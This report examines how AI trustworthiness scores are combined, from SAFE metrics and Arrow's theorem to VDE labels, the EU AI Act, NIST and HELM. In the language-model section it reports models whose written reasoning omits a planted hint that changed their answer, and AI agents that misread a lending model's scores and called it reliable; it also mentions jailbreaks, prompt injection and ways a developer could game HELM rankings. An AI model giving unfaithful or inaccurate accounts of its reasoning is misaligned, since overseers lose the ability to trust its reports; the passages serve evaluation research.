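Another approach is to measure every dimension with the same formula. Giudici, Babaei and Raffinetti, in *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, derive all their metrics from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. They argue that the results are consistent and easy to interpret because each is a percentage of an ideal. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (2026) adds that metrics from one family can be combined into an overall score.

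The base metric is Rank Graduation Accuracy (RGA). Suppose four borrowers repay $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and a model predicts the right order except that it swaps the middle two. We add up the repayments in three different orders and record the running share of the total:

| Order | Running share |
|---|---|
| Smallest repayment first (Lorenz curve) | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 |
| Largest repayment first (dual curve) | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1 |
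| Smallest prediction first (concordance curve) | 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 1 |

RGA = sum of (dual − concordance) / sum of (dual − Lorenz) = 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9

A perfect order scores 1, a reversed order scores 0 and random predictions score about 0.5. For yes-or-no outcomes, RGA equals the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases.

The same formula can compare other pairs of lists. In *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Giudici explains that comparing a model's predictions before and after a change to the data measures robustness, comparing them with and without a feature measures how much that feature explains, and comparing groups measures fairness. None of these comparisons measures energy use. The S in SAFE has stood for both "security" and "sustainability", and the SAFE entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines sustainability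 as robustness to anomalous or manipulated data.

Babaei and Giudici tested whether the shared formula makes the values comparable. They measured one model, which predicts the salary growth of bank employees, with both the rank formula and R², the share of variance explained. To test robustness, they swapped the highest and lowest 5% of values in the inputs.

| Same model, same data | Rank formula | R² |
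|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.76 | 0.04 |

Measured by ranks, the model reaches 76% of ideal robustness. Measured by R², the swap changed the predictions almost as much as they had originally varied. Babaei and Giudici regard the two kinds of metric as complementary, one for order and one for exact values. But although the metrics within each column share a unit, a bank averaging accuracy and robustness would get 0.83 from the rank column and 0.22 from the R² column, so sharing a unit doesn't settle how robust the model is.

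The robustness figure also depends on how much of the data the evaluator swaps. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) measures the area under the curve across all levels of disturbance instead of picking one level. This makes results less arbitrary but gives mild and extreme disturbances equal weight. Auricchio, Bernardelli and colleagues (2025) concede in *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* that the data behind accuracy, robustness and explainability often differ in structure and meaning, which makes direct comparison difficult.

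Even with comparable scores, the evaluator would still have to choose a rule. Giudici lists three SAFE scores for five models that predict the price of bitcoin. These are the top three by average:

| Model | Robustness | Accuracy | Explainability | Average, recalculated | Product, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.924 | 0.887 | 0.178 | 0.663 | 0.146 |
| RBF | 0.954 | 0.452 | 0.544 | 0.650 | 0.235 |
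| MLP | 0.966 | 0.452 | 0.511 | 0.643 | 0.223 |

GRU ranks first by the average of its scores and third by their product. Giudici's table has a column headed "Prob" that matches 1 minus the product for four of the five models. This would be the probability of failing at least one test only if each score were the independent probability of passing one, and an explainability score of 0.178 is not a probability. *Statistical Methods for Safe Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) still considers several ways of combining the metrics, from weighted means to decision theory.

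A common unit can also give false confidence about what a number means. Giudici shows a report that AI agents wrote about a lending model from its SAFE scores. Explainability was 0.1673 for gender and 0.0001 for race. A value near 0 means that removing the variable hardly changes the predictions, so the score for race was good news and the high score for gender was the warning sign. The agents instead took the race score to mean that race's influence was poorly understood, and they called the model a reliable choice despite the gender score.

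### Combining ranks, and Arrow's theorem

An evaluator who doubts that the scores are comparable can discard them and keep only the order of the models on each dimension. The simplest rule is a majority vote, with each dimension as a voter. On MIRAI's Census Income results, this leads in a circle:

| Better model on | MLP or SVM? | SVM or TabResNet? | TabResNet or MLP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | MLP | TabResNet | TabResNet |
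| Fairness | MLP | TabResNet | TabResNet |
| Sustainability | MLP | SVM | MLP |
| Robustness | SVM | SVM | MLP |
| Privacy | SVM | SVM | TabResNet |
| Majority | MLP, 3–2 | SVM, 3–2 | TabResNet, 3–2 |

The Borda count avoids circular rankings by giving each model one point for every rival it beats on each dimension. The MLP gets 16 points, the SVM 15, and TabResNet and the transformer 14 each. The decision tree comes last with 7. But if the bank removes the decision tree, the MLP, the SVM and TabResNet tie at 11.

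The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every such rule has a fault of some kind. With three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- It produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If every dimension ranks A above B, so does the final ranking.
- The order of A and B doesn't depend on any other candidate.
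- No single dimension always decides the result.

Majority voting fails the first condition and the Borda count fails the third.

The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't imply that every aggregate score is arbitrary. An average of scores measured against fixed references meets the last three conditions and never produces circular rankings. However, it needs scores that are comparable across dimensions, so an evaluator who averages has assumed how much sustainability 0.1 of fairness is worth. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that knowing the size of the differences within each dimension doesn't help without such comparability.

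The theorem also does not rule out the Pareto front, which meets the last three conditions by leaving some models unranked. A rule that can fail in theory may still work on a particular set of models, and the evaluator can check this by removing candidates one at a time.

### How much does the rule matter?

Research on company sustainability ratings suggests that the combining rule may be a minor source of disagreement. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six rating agencies and attributed 56% of their disagreement to differences in how they measured the same property, 38% to differences in which properties they included, and only 6% to differences in weights.

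Nobody has published the same breakdown for AI models, but RAISE and MIRAI show a similar pattern. No choice of weights would reconcile the transformer's scores of 0.99 and 0.20 for resistance to attack on German Credit. A bank with limited time should probably spend more of it checking the attack than choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean.

### Testing a ranking before publishing it

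Recalculating the ranking under many reasonable rules shows how much the choice of rule matters. In an independent audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI, published by Adeleke and colleagues, the auditors combined seven kinds of normalisation, three sets of weights and two kinds of mean to make 42 versions. Five more versions used rank-based methods, including the Borda count, and a 48th left out the estimates for missing data.

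Norway came first in every version of the ranking used to calculate the published ranges. Ranks in the middle of the table varied much more. South Africa ranked 77th, with a range from 48th to 79th, and China ranked 42nd, with a range from 40th to 72nd. Using the geometric mean changed the ranking most, largely because many countries had scores of zero.

The audit also found unequal influence despite the equal weights. The indicator for fairness and non-discrimination had a correlation of 0.93 with the score for its dimension, compared with 0.70 for the environmental impact indicator. Adeleke and colleagues kept the weights equal for simplicity.

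The audit could justify wider ranges than those published. The published ranges cover only the 15 versions with arithmetic means and linear normalisation, and they exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues argue that these versions are closest to their chosen method. But the ranges leave out the geometric means and rank-based rules that changed the ranking most, so South Africa's position may be even less certain than its range suggests.

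A small audit of the same kind is easy to run on MIRAI. These are the models' ranks on Census Income under five rules:

| Census Income, recalculated except for the first column | As published | Without sustainability | Geometric mean | Minimum | Borda count | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1–3 |
| MLP | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Decision tree | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3–6 |
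| XGBoost | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4–6 |
| TabResNet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 (tied) | 1–5 |
| Transformer | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 (tied) | 1–6 |

The SVM and the MLP stay in the top three throughout, and the two tree models never reach the top two. The transformer can rank anywhere from first to last, so a bank should look up its actual energy use before accepting or rejecting it.

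## How do labels, standards and laws report several dimensions?

Labels and standards usually grade each dimension separately and give no total score. Laws set separate duties, and a company has to meet every duty that applies to it. But a label can still average the measurements within a dimension, so a good result may offset a bad one there.

### Five letters and no total

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) is a German specification for describing how trustworthy an AI product is. VDE, an association for electrical engineering and information technology, published it in April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. It contains rules for grading a product from A to G on transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. The product gets a separate grade for each of the five, with no overall grade or pass mark, although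 a buyer or a public authority can set its own minimum grade for any of the five.

VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables, the four levels behind each letter:

| Level | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | a general concern | fairness |
| Criterion | what would fulfil or violate the value | assuring fairness during development |
| Indicator | a question that helps to check the criterion | Are metrics in place to track fairness? |
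| Observable | a possible answer, with a grade | "One metric is in place" gets an E |

A value corresponds to a dimension and an indicator to a metric, but most indicators assess documents and procedures rather than the model's performance. On the indicator in the table, a supplier with no fairness metric gets a G, and a supplier with several gets at least a D. An A requires metrics that cover the product's whole life, that the affected groups helped develop, and that the supplier documents publicly. The grade doesn't depend on the size of any gap between groups, so a bank that approves 80% of men and 60% of women could get an A for tracking the difference well.

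The energy indicators work in a similar way. One grades the data centres used for development by their share of renewable energy, from less than 20% (G) to at least 99% in a climate-positive centre (A). Another covers whether the supplier has published a report on the energy used in training. Neither grades the amount of energy used, so a large transformer trained on wind power would get a better grade for its energy source than a small decision tree trained on coal power.

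A supplier can answer questions about procedure for almost any kind of AI product, but such questions can also reward paperwork. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*, the 2020 report that introduced this approach to AI, warned that looking only at process may invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

### What do A, A and G add up to?

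To combine indicators into a criterion, the evaluator turns the letters into numbers from A = 0 to G = 6, averages them, rounds the result and turns it back into a letter. For indicators graded A, A and G:

(0 + 0 + 6) / 3 = 2, which is a C

Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A necessary indicator, which the specification calls a negative anchor, gives the criterion a G if its own grade is G. A sufficient indicator, or positive anchor, gives the criterion an A if its own grade is A. The evaluator checks the necessary indicators first.

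| Status of the three indicators | Grade for the criterion |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | C |
| The G is a necessary indicator | G |
| One of the As is a sufficient indicator | A |
| Both of the above | G |

The same three answers can therefore produce an A, a C or a G. A necessary indicator works like a minimum requirement, but only at G, the bottom of the scale. If the supplier improves that indicator from G to F, the average becomes (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67, which rounds to 2, and the criterion moves from G to C.

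Averaging also hides differences between indicators, so grades of C, C and C give the same result as A, A and G. The rounding rule is unclear in some cases. The average for A, A and B is 0.33, which is an A under ordinary rounding but a B if the evaluator always rounds up. Under the specification, evaluators must round "to the next integer", and its example, in which 0.5 becomes 1, fits both readings.

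The evaluator then averages the criteria to get the letter for the value. All criteria count equally, and none is necessary or sufficient. Fairness has three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecology. A company with a G for the first and an A for the other two gets a C for fairness. So a company that never checked its loan model for bias could make up for much of that by monitoring its suppliers, running on renewable power, publishing its energy use and recycling its old computers.

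The indicators also have unequal weight, as the metrics do in RAISE. The development criterion has seven indicators and the ecology criterion has three. If all of them are ordinary and we ignore rounding, each development indicator makes up 1/21 of the fairness grade and each ecology indicator makes up 1/9. Disposing of electronic waste then counts more than twice as much as analysing the data for harmful bias.

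Hauschke and Hildebrandt use a stricter rule for products with several parts, giving each indicator the lowest grade that any part earned. If a bank trained its model on three datasets whose documentation earned an A, an A and a G, the documentation indicator gets a G, whereas an average would have given it a C.

Some indicators don't apply to every product, such as those on personal data when a product collects none. The evaluator leaves these out and divides by the number that remain. This avoids default values like the 0.5 that MIRAI seems to give decision trees for randomisation tests.

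### Where did sustainability go?

In the 2020 report, a group led by VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, proposed an AI ethics label modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances. The label had six letter grades, including one for environmental sustainability. VDE's 2022 specification had five letter grades, and ecology became a third of the fairness grade.

The 2020 report may explain the move, because the AI Ethics Impact Group described environmental sustainability as a form of justice between generations. On that view, sustainability reasonably belongs under fairness. But a buyer who sees only the letters can no longer tell how a product rates on sustainability, because a C for fairness could mean that the supplier ignored either bias or the environment.

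Two other German schemes have no sustainability dimension. One is the assessment catalogue of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, which Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The other is the MISSION KI quality standard of November 2025, which the OECD's *MISSION KI* summarises.

| Scheme | Dimensions | Environmental impact |
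|---|---|---|
| AI ethics label, 2020 | transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability, environmental sustainability | its own grade |
| Fraunhofer catalogue, 2021 (English version 2023) | fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, data protection | not a dimension |
| VDE SPEC 90012, 2022 | transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, reliability | a third of fairness |
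| MISSION KI, 2025 | data quality and protection, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability, cybersecurity | not a dimension |

TÜV SÜD, a testing company, considers energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety when it tests low-risk AI for its voluntary mark.

VDE's specification also departed from the 2020 proposal by mostly averaging grades. The AI Ethics Impact Group had compared two ways of combining them. School marks are averaged, so a B in one test offsets a D in another. In a water-quality rating, a bad phosphate level lowers the result however good the salt level is. The group recommended the second approach, because checking a system for bias achieves nothing if the supplier ignores the results. It conceded that suppliers would have little reason to exceed the minimum for a grade, and suggested adding a "+" for those that do. The necessary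 indicators in VDE's specification partly prevent good grades from offsetting bad ones.

The specification improves on the 2020 report's illustration in one respect, because it has the supplier choose a definition of fairness, justify it and track it. In the illustration, the best grade for checking training data required demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity together, which no useful model can achieve when groups repay at different rates.

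### Deciding what matters before grading

The letters on a label don't show how good a product has to be for a given use. The AI Ethics Impact Group wanted a product to carry the same letters everywhere, with a separate analysis of each use. That analysis would consider how much harm the system could do and how much people depend on its decisions. It would place each use in one of five classes, from those that need no ethical rating to those where nobody should use an algorithm.

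The MISSION KI standard starts with an analysis of how an AI system will be used. It is a voluntary scheme for start-ups and small companies whose systems fall below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. VDE, PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer developed it together, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). A bank could apply it to a tool that sorts incoming letters, but it isn't meant for a model that assesses loan applicants.

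VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) lists four steps:

1. The company describes the system, its purpose and its limits.
2. It analyses the harm that could follow if the system fails, and sets a protection need for each requirement, typically high, moderate or low.
3. It grades the system from A to D, using the same chain from values to observables as VDE SPEC 90012.
4. It writes a report on how far the system meets the requirements and where it could improve.

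The protection need determines the grade the system has to reach, and a high need requires an A, for example. A B for transparency might therefore be enough for one product and too low for another. In software that distributes electricity, non-discrimination hardly matters, but operators have to understand why the power went where it did. A company can set aside some dimensions when they don't apply, but it always has to assess reliability.

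The report contains a pass or fail as well as the grades. According to the OECD entry, a pass means the documented measures seem appropriate to the needs, but the standard doesn't quantify the remaining risk. External checking is optional, so a pass may rest entirely on the company's own assessment.

The entry is inconsistent about whether a system must meet the target on every criterion or only on each of the six values. If the target applies to every criterion, good protection of personal data can't make up for poor data quality. If it applies only to each value, the result depends on how the company combines the grades for these two criteria, which belong to the same value.

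### Fraunhofer's rule for conflicts between dimensions

The Fraunhofer catalogue uses a written argument instead of an average score. The assessor first judges how much damage a failure in each dimension could cause. This determines the dimension's protection requirement, and if it is low, the assessor leaves that dimension out. For the rest, the company identifies the risks, sets its own targets, justifies them and documents how it has met them. Poretschkin and colleagues give no universal thresholds, because a limit that suits a spelling aid would be too loose for software that verifies signatures.

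Poretschkin and colleagues never allow a low requirement for reliability. They argue that if errors didn't matter at all, a random generator could replace the AI system, and that the other dimensions can't be assessed meaningfully without some basic level of performance. MIRAI has no such rule, so a constant prediction could rank first on Diabetes.

At the end, the assessor describes the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible or unacceptable, and combines the results as follows:

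| Remaining risks | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Negligible in every relevant dimension | trustworthy |
| Unacceptable in at least one | not trustworthy |
| Non-negligible in some, unacceptable in none | trustworthy only if the company shows that conflicts between dimensions make the risks practically unavoidable, and justifies its priorities |

Poretschkin and colleagues illustrate the conflicts with a credit model. More information about applicants usually makes the model more accurate, but some of it may be too sensitive to use. Equal approval rates can conflict with accurate predictions. The most reliable model may be one that experts can't interpret, and Poretschkin and colleagues think a bank may accept weaker performance for interpretability in such a sensitive setting. Letting staff intervene in decisions can also give attackers another way into the system. Somebody in the organisation has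 to approve the trade-offs and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

The word "unavoidable" makes this rule demanding. Tran and colleagues, for instance, eased the conflict between fairness and robustness by capping the loss, so a company that hadn't tried such a remedy could hardly call the conflict unavoidable. In a MIRAI total, by contrast, a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another, whether or not a better model was possible.

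The catalogue's weakness is that its verdict depends on judgement. Assessors may disagree about whether a gap of five percentage points is negligible, and companies can set different targets for similar products. The written reasons at least let readers see where the judgements differ.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission considered a voluntary EU-wide labelling scheme, but it chose binding requirements for high-risk systems instead. Credit assessment is listed as a high-risk use, as the National Law Review notes, so the requirements would apply to the bank's loan model.

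Most of the duties bind the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts its name on it. Others bind the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own loan model is both. These are the main duties on the dimensions in a responsibility profile:

| Dimension | Duty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups (Article 13) | provider of a high-risk system |
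| Transparency | Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them (Article 26) | deployer |
| Transparency | Make clear to people that they are dealing with a chatbot (Article 50) | provider of the chatbot |
| Fairness | Examine the training, validation and test data for possible bias, and take steps to prevent or reduce it (Article 10) | provider of a high-risk system |
| Robustness | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including against manipulated inputs (Article 15) | provider of a high-risk system |
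| Energy | Document the known or estimated energy consumption of the model (Article 53 and Annex XI) | provider of a general-purpose model, with an exemption for some open-source models |

A rejected loan applicant can also ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

The energy duty covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but not the bank's loan model. The loan model's technical documentation must describe the computing resources used in development, but the Act doesn't limit those resources or require a carbon figure. It leaves the environmental impact of other systems largely to technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct.

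None of these duties has a minimum score. The provider has to examine its data for bias, but the Act doesn't set a maximum gap in approvals between men and women. Laws against discrimination apply separately.

The duties are also independent of each other. A high-risk system has to meet every requirement that applies to it, and no provision lets a provider make up for failing one by exceeding another. *Roadmap Pilot*, from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, likewise covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in one chapter and human oversight in another. Suppose a bank never examined its data for bias but built a model that withstands every known attack. The model's robustness would raise its average score, but the bank would still have breached Article 10 of the Act and could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

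Providers still face trade-offs in how they meet the requirements, and they have to record in the technical documentation any they made in choosing technical solutions. A bank could therefore explain there why it chose a slightly less accurate model that was easier to oversee, as long as the accuracy was still appropriate.

The Act has its own label, the CE mark, which a provider puts on a high-risk system after checking that it meets the Act's requirements. For credit models, the provider does this check itself. The mark has no grades, so it doesn't show a loan applicant how fair or robust the model is. More detailed information goes to the deployer and the authorities.

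### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including energy documentation | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
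| High-risk systems that stand alone, such as credit models | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act's duties on bias and robustness will not apply to a bank's loan model until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the starting date for general-purpose models, and the Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *EU AI Act timeline* gives the starting date for chatbots.

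The amendment also eases one conflict between fairness and privacy. A bank can't compare its treatment of ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which EU data-protection law normally forbids it to process. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the American law firm Orrick, reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that the extension also covers correcting bias. Gender isn't a specially protected category, so comparing men and women never required this permission.

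### NIST leaves the balance to the organisation

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary counterpart, the *AI Risk Management Framework*, in 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Under the framework, organisations should also assess and document environmental impact, although it isn't one of the seven characteristics.

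NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics, so a model that never finds a patient at risk would fail before anyone looked at its fairness. NIST also says trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. This approach is closer to the minimum rule than to an average.

However, NIST doesn't expect an organisation to maximise every characteristic. It notes that trade-offs are common, such as those between privacy and interpretability or between privacy and accuracy, and that not every characteristic matters in every setting. The framework sets no weights or thresholds. NIST asks organisations to decide how much risk they can tolerate, make trade-offs openly and justify them in the context of the use, so two banks could follow the framework carefully and still choose different models.

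### Do people understand the labels?

There is little evidence that labels help people choose AI products. The AI Ethics Impact Group states that product labels have proven useful to consumers, industry and regulators, but it cites no study. VDE hopes that public authorities will use MISSION KI's criteria to compare products when buying them, but the OECD catalogue lists no use cases for the standard so far.

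For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about their reactions to labels. Labels raised people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about data protection but is less able to ease worries about how well the system works.

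Greater trust is only useful if the product deserves it. Explanations, too, sometimes raised reviewers' confidence without improving their accuracy. The comparison with the energy label for appliances is also weaker than it looks, because a fridge's letter reflects its measured electricity use, whereas VDE's letter for fairness combines bias checks, working conditions and recycling.

A better test would give people a choice with a right answer. Researchers could show buyers two loan models that both have a C for fairness, one from a supplier that ignored bias and one from a supplier that ignored energy use. They could then check whether buyers notice the difference when they see only the five letters, and when the label also lists the criteria.

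## Can large language models be given such a profile?

Large language models can be given only a partial profile. An evaluator can test a model's fairness, robustness and energy use on a particular task, but the results may not hold for other tasks, and there is no accepted measure of its explainability.

### What changes when a model writes text

The bank's loan model does one job, and its only answers are "approve" and "reject". Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot built on a large language model. Customers ask it to compare mortgages, explain a fee or draft a complaint. It may be reliable at one of these tasks and poor at another, so any score depends on which tasks the evaluator picks.

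Fairness is harder to measure because the chatbot doesn't decide applications, so there are no approval rates to compare. The evaluator has to create the comparison with prompts, for example by asking the same mortgage question 100 times as a man and 100 times as a woman. If 60 answers to the man and 45 to the woman encourage an application, the gap is 0.15. But someone has to decide what counts as encouragement, and a differently worded question might produce a different gap.

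The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) avoids that judgement by using multiple-choice questions. A question in this style might mention a man and a woman who both asked about a loan, then ask which of them was bad with money. The text doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that always gave this answer would look perfectly fair, much like the constant prediction in MIRAI's Diabetes results. BBQ therefore also includes a version of each question in which the text contains the answer.

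Robustness also has to be measured differently, because an edit to a text has no natural size equivalent to the ε in an attack on tabular data. A customer might make a typing error, rephrase a question or try to talk the chatbot out of its rules (a jailbreak). An attacker might hide an instruction in a document the chatbot reads (prompt injection). A model can resist one of these and fail against another.

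### Can anyone score a chatbot's explanations?

The SHAP explanation of the rejected loan application had three numbers, one for each feature. A chatbot's features are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it generates its answer one token at a time. Explaining a 300-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt in the same way would take 600,000 numbers, one for the effect of each prompt token on each answer token, which is too many for any customer to use. That count leaves out the effect of earlier tokens in the answer on later ones.

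Researchers have proposed other tests. One examines the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The evaluator adds a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting that the answer is C, and looks for cases where the hint changes the model's answer:

faithfulness = cases where the reasoning mentions the hint / cases where the hint changed the answer

When Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse. The test also covers only influences that the evaluator planted, so a bank can't use it to find other influences that a model's reasoning leaves out.

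Another test, proposed in 2023, checks whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer she can't have a certain loan because she is self-employed. A reader would expect it to tell other self-employed customers the same. The evaluator asks the chatbot about such customers and counts how often the reader's prediction is right. In the original experiments, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions, and the more convincing explanations were no more accurate.

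A third approach is to look inside the model. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing which internal features contributed to an answer. Its researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It is a research tool and doesn't produce a score that a bank could put next to a fairness score.

These tests measure different things, and none has become standard. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the standardised data needed to track explainability, fairness and privacy over time does not exist.

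### HELM's seven categories

The best-known attempt to score language models on several dimensions is HELM, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released in November 2022 with the paper *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. HELM had seven categories of metric: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. These cover three of the four dimensions in RAISE, with efficiency standing in for sustainability, but not explainability.

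The software measured robustness and fairness by altering the test questions and checking whether the model still answered correctly. For robustness it might add typing errors, and for fairness it might change the dialect or the gender of the people mentioned.

About a year later, the team released a smaller version without these tests. Liang, Mai and colleagues explain in *HELM Lite* that the robustness and fairness results had correlated well with accuracy. They also dropped calibration, because outsiders could no longer access the probabilities of many newer models.

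The correlation is a weaker reason than it seems. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the questions are in another dialect, and a second model's falls from 70% to 69%. The first model is still more accurate, so a metric based on accuracy after the change ranks it higher for fairness, even though its accuracy fell by ten points and the second model's by only one. A bank that wants to treat its customers alike needs to know the size of the drop.

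### How a weaker model can change the winner

HELM's tests used different units, so the team ranked models by how often they beat one another:

mean win rate = average, over all tests, of the share of other models that the model beats

Liang and colleagues chose this rule because averaging unlike metrics is hard to interpret. They acknowledge the disadvantage that a win rate depends on the other models in the comparison.

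Suppose the bank compares chatbots A and B on five tests, and then C enters:

| | Scores on the five tests | Average score | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 12, 12, 12, 8, 8 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | – | 0.2 |

Before C is added, B beats A on three tests and A beats B on two. Adding C raises A's win rate on the three tests it lost to B from zero to one half, because A now beats one of its two rivals there. B's win rate stays the same, because it was already perfect on those three tests and C beats B on the other two. A therefore moves ahead of B, although neither has changed and C is worse than A on every test.

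The example extends one from *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* by Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in which the third model produces a tie. They also found a real case at the top of HELM's ranking, where OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL swapped places depending on whether Cohere Medium was in the comparison. Such cases are likely because companies often release several sizes of the same model, and the smaller ones tend to be slightly worse at everything. The mean win rate is a variant of the Borda count and, like it, depends on which other candidates are included.

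A developer could also cause a reversal on purpose. Perlitz and colleagues point out that a developer could enter many near-copies of its own model, each with one extra mistake per test. It could also leave out a bad result, since HELM skipped missing tests when averaging. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 averages 0.6 and loses to a rival with 0.8 on all three tests. If its developer doesn't report the third test, the model averages 0.9 and wins.

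The choice of tests also affected the ranking. Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of tests from HELM's 16 and recalculated the ranking each time. Neighbouring models near the top swapped places about 22% of the time. Counting each dataset separately, without grouping related ones, reduced this to 14%. They advise evaluators to keep scores for distinct abilities separate where possible.

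### From win rates back to averages

Later HELM leaderboards used a plain mean of the test scores. Examples are HELM Long Context (September 2025), which covers questions about very long texts, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (December 2025). Under this rule, adding a model can't reverse the order of two others, because their scores stay the same.

The choice still affects the ranking. The published results for HELM Long Context are detailed enough to recalculate the win rates of all 11 models. These are the top five by mean score:

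| HELM Long Context | Mean score, as published | Mean win rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 0.68 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 0.70 |

Llama 4 Maverick is fifth by mean score but second by win rate, partly because it summarises novels well and win rates count a narrow lead as much as a wide one. Scores on the summary test range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so that test can change a model's mean by at most 0.013, while one of the question-answering tests can change it by 0.07. As with fairness in MIRAI, a test on which the models score similarly has little influence on an equally weighted mean.

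HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations. The policy warns that tests may stop working as companies change or withdraw their models, so a bank can't rely on HELM to compare the models it could buy today.

### COMPL-AI's tests for the EU AI Act

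Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in October 2024. They turned six principles behind the EU AI Act, such as transparency and non-discrimination, into technical requirements. They then chose existing tests for the requirements they could measure and ran them on 12 language models. The models did worst on robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

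Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the averages were much higher than some of the individual scores. Reuters reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged at least 0.75. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 0.89. But in the tests for discriminatory output, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.46 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B Chat scored 0.37.

Even an average of 0.89 doesn't show that a model complies with the Act, whose duties are separate and have no minimum scores. COMPL-AI is more useful for finding weak points. A bank that saw the 0.37 would know to test how its chatbot treats different groups of customers.

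### ImpactBench and the AI Nutrition Label

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests how a chatbot behaves towards its users, using 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as discouraging other relationships. A model passes a metric if it shows the helpful behaviour or avoids the harmful one.

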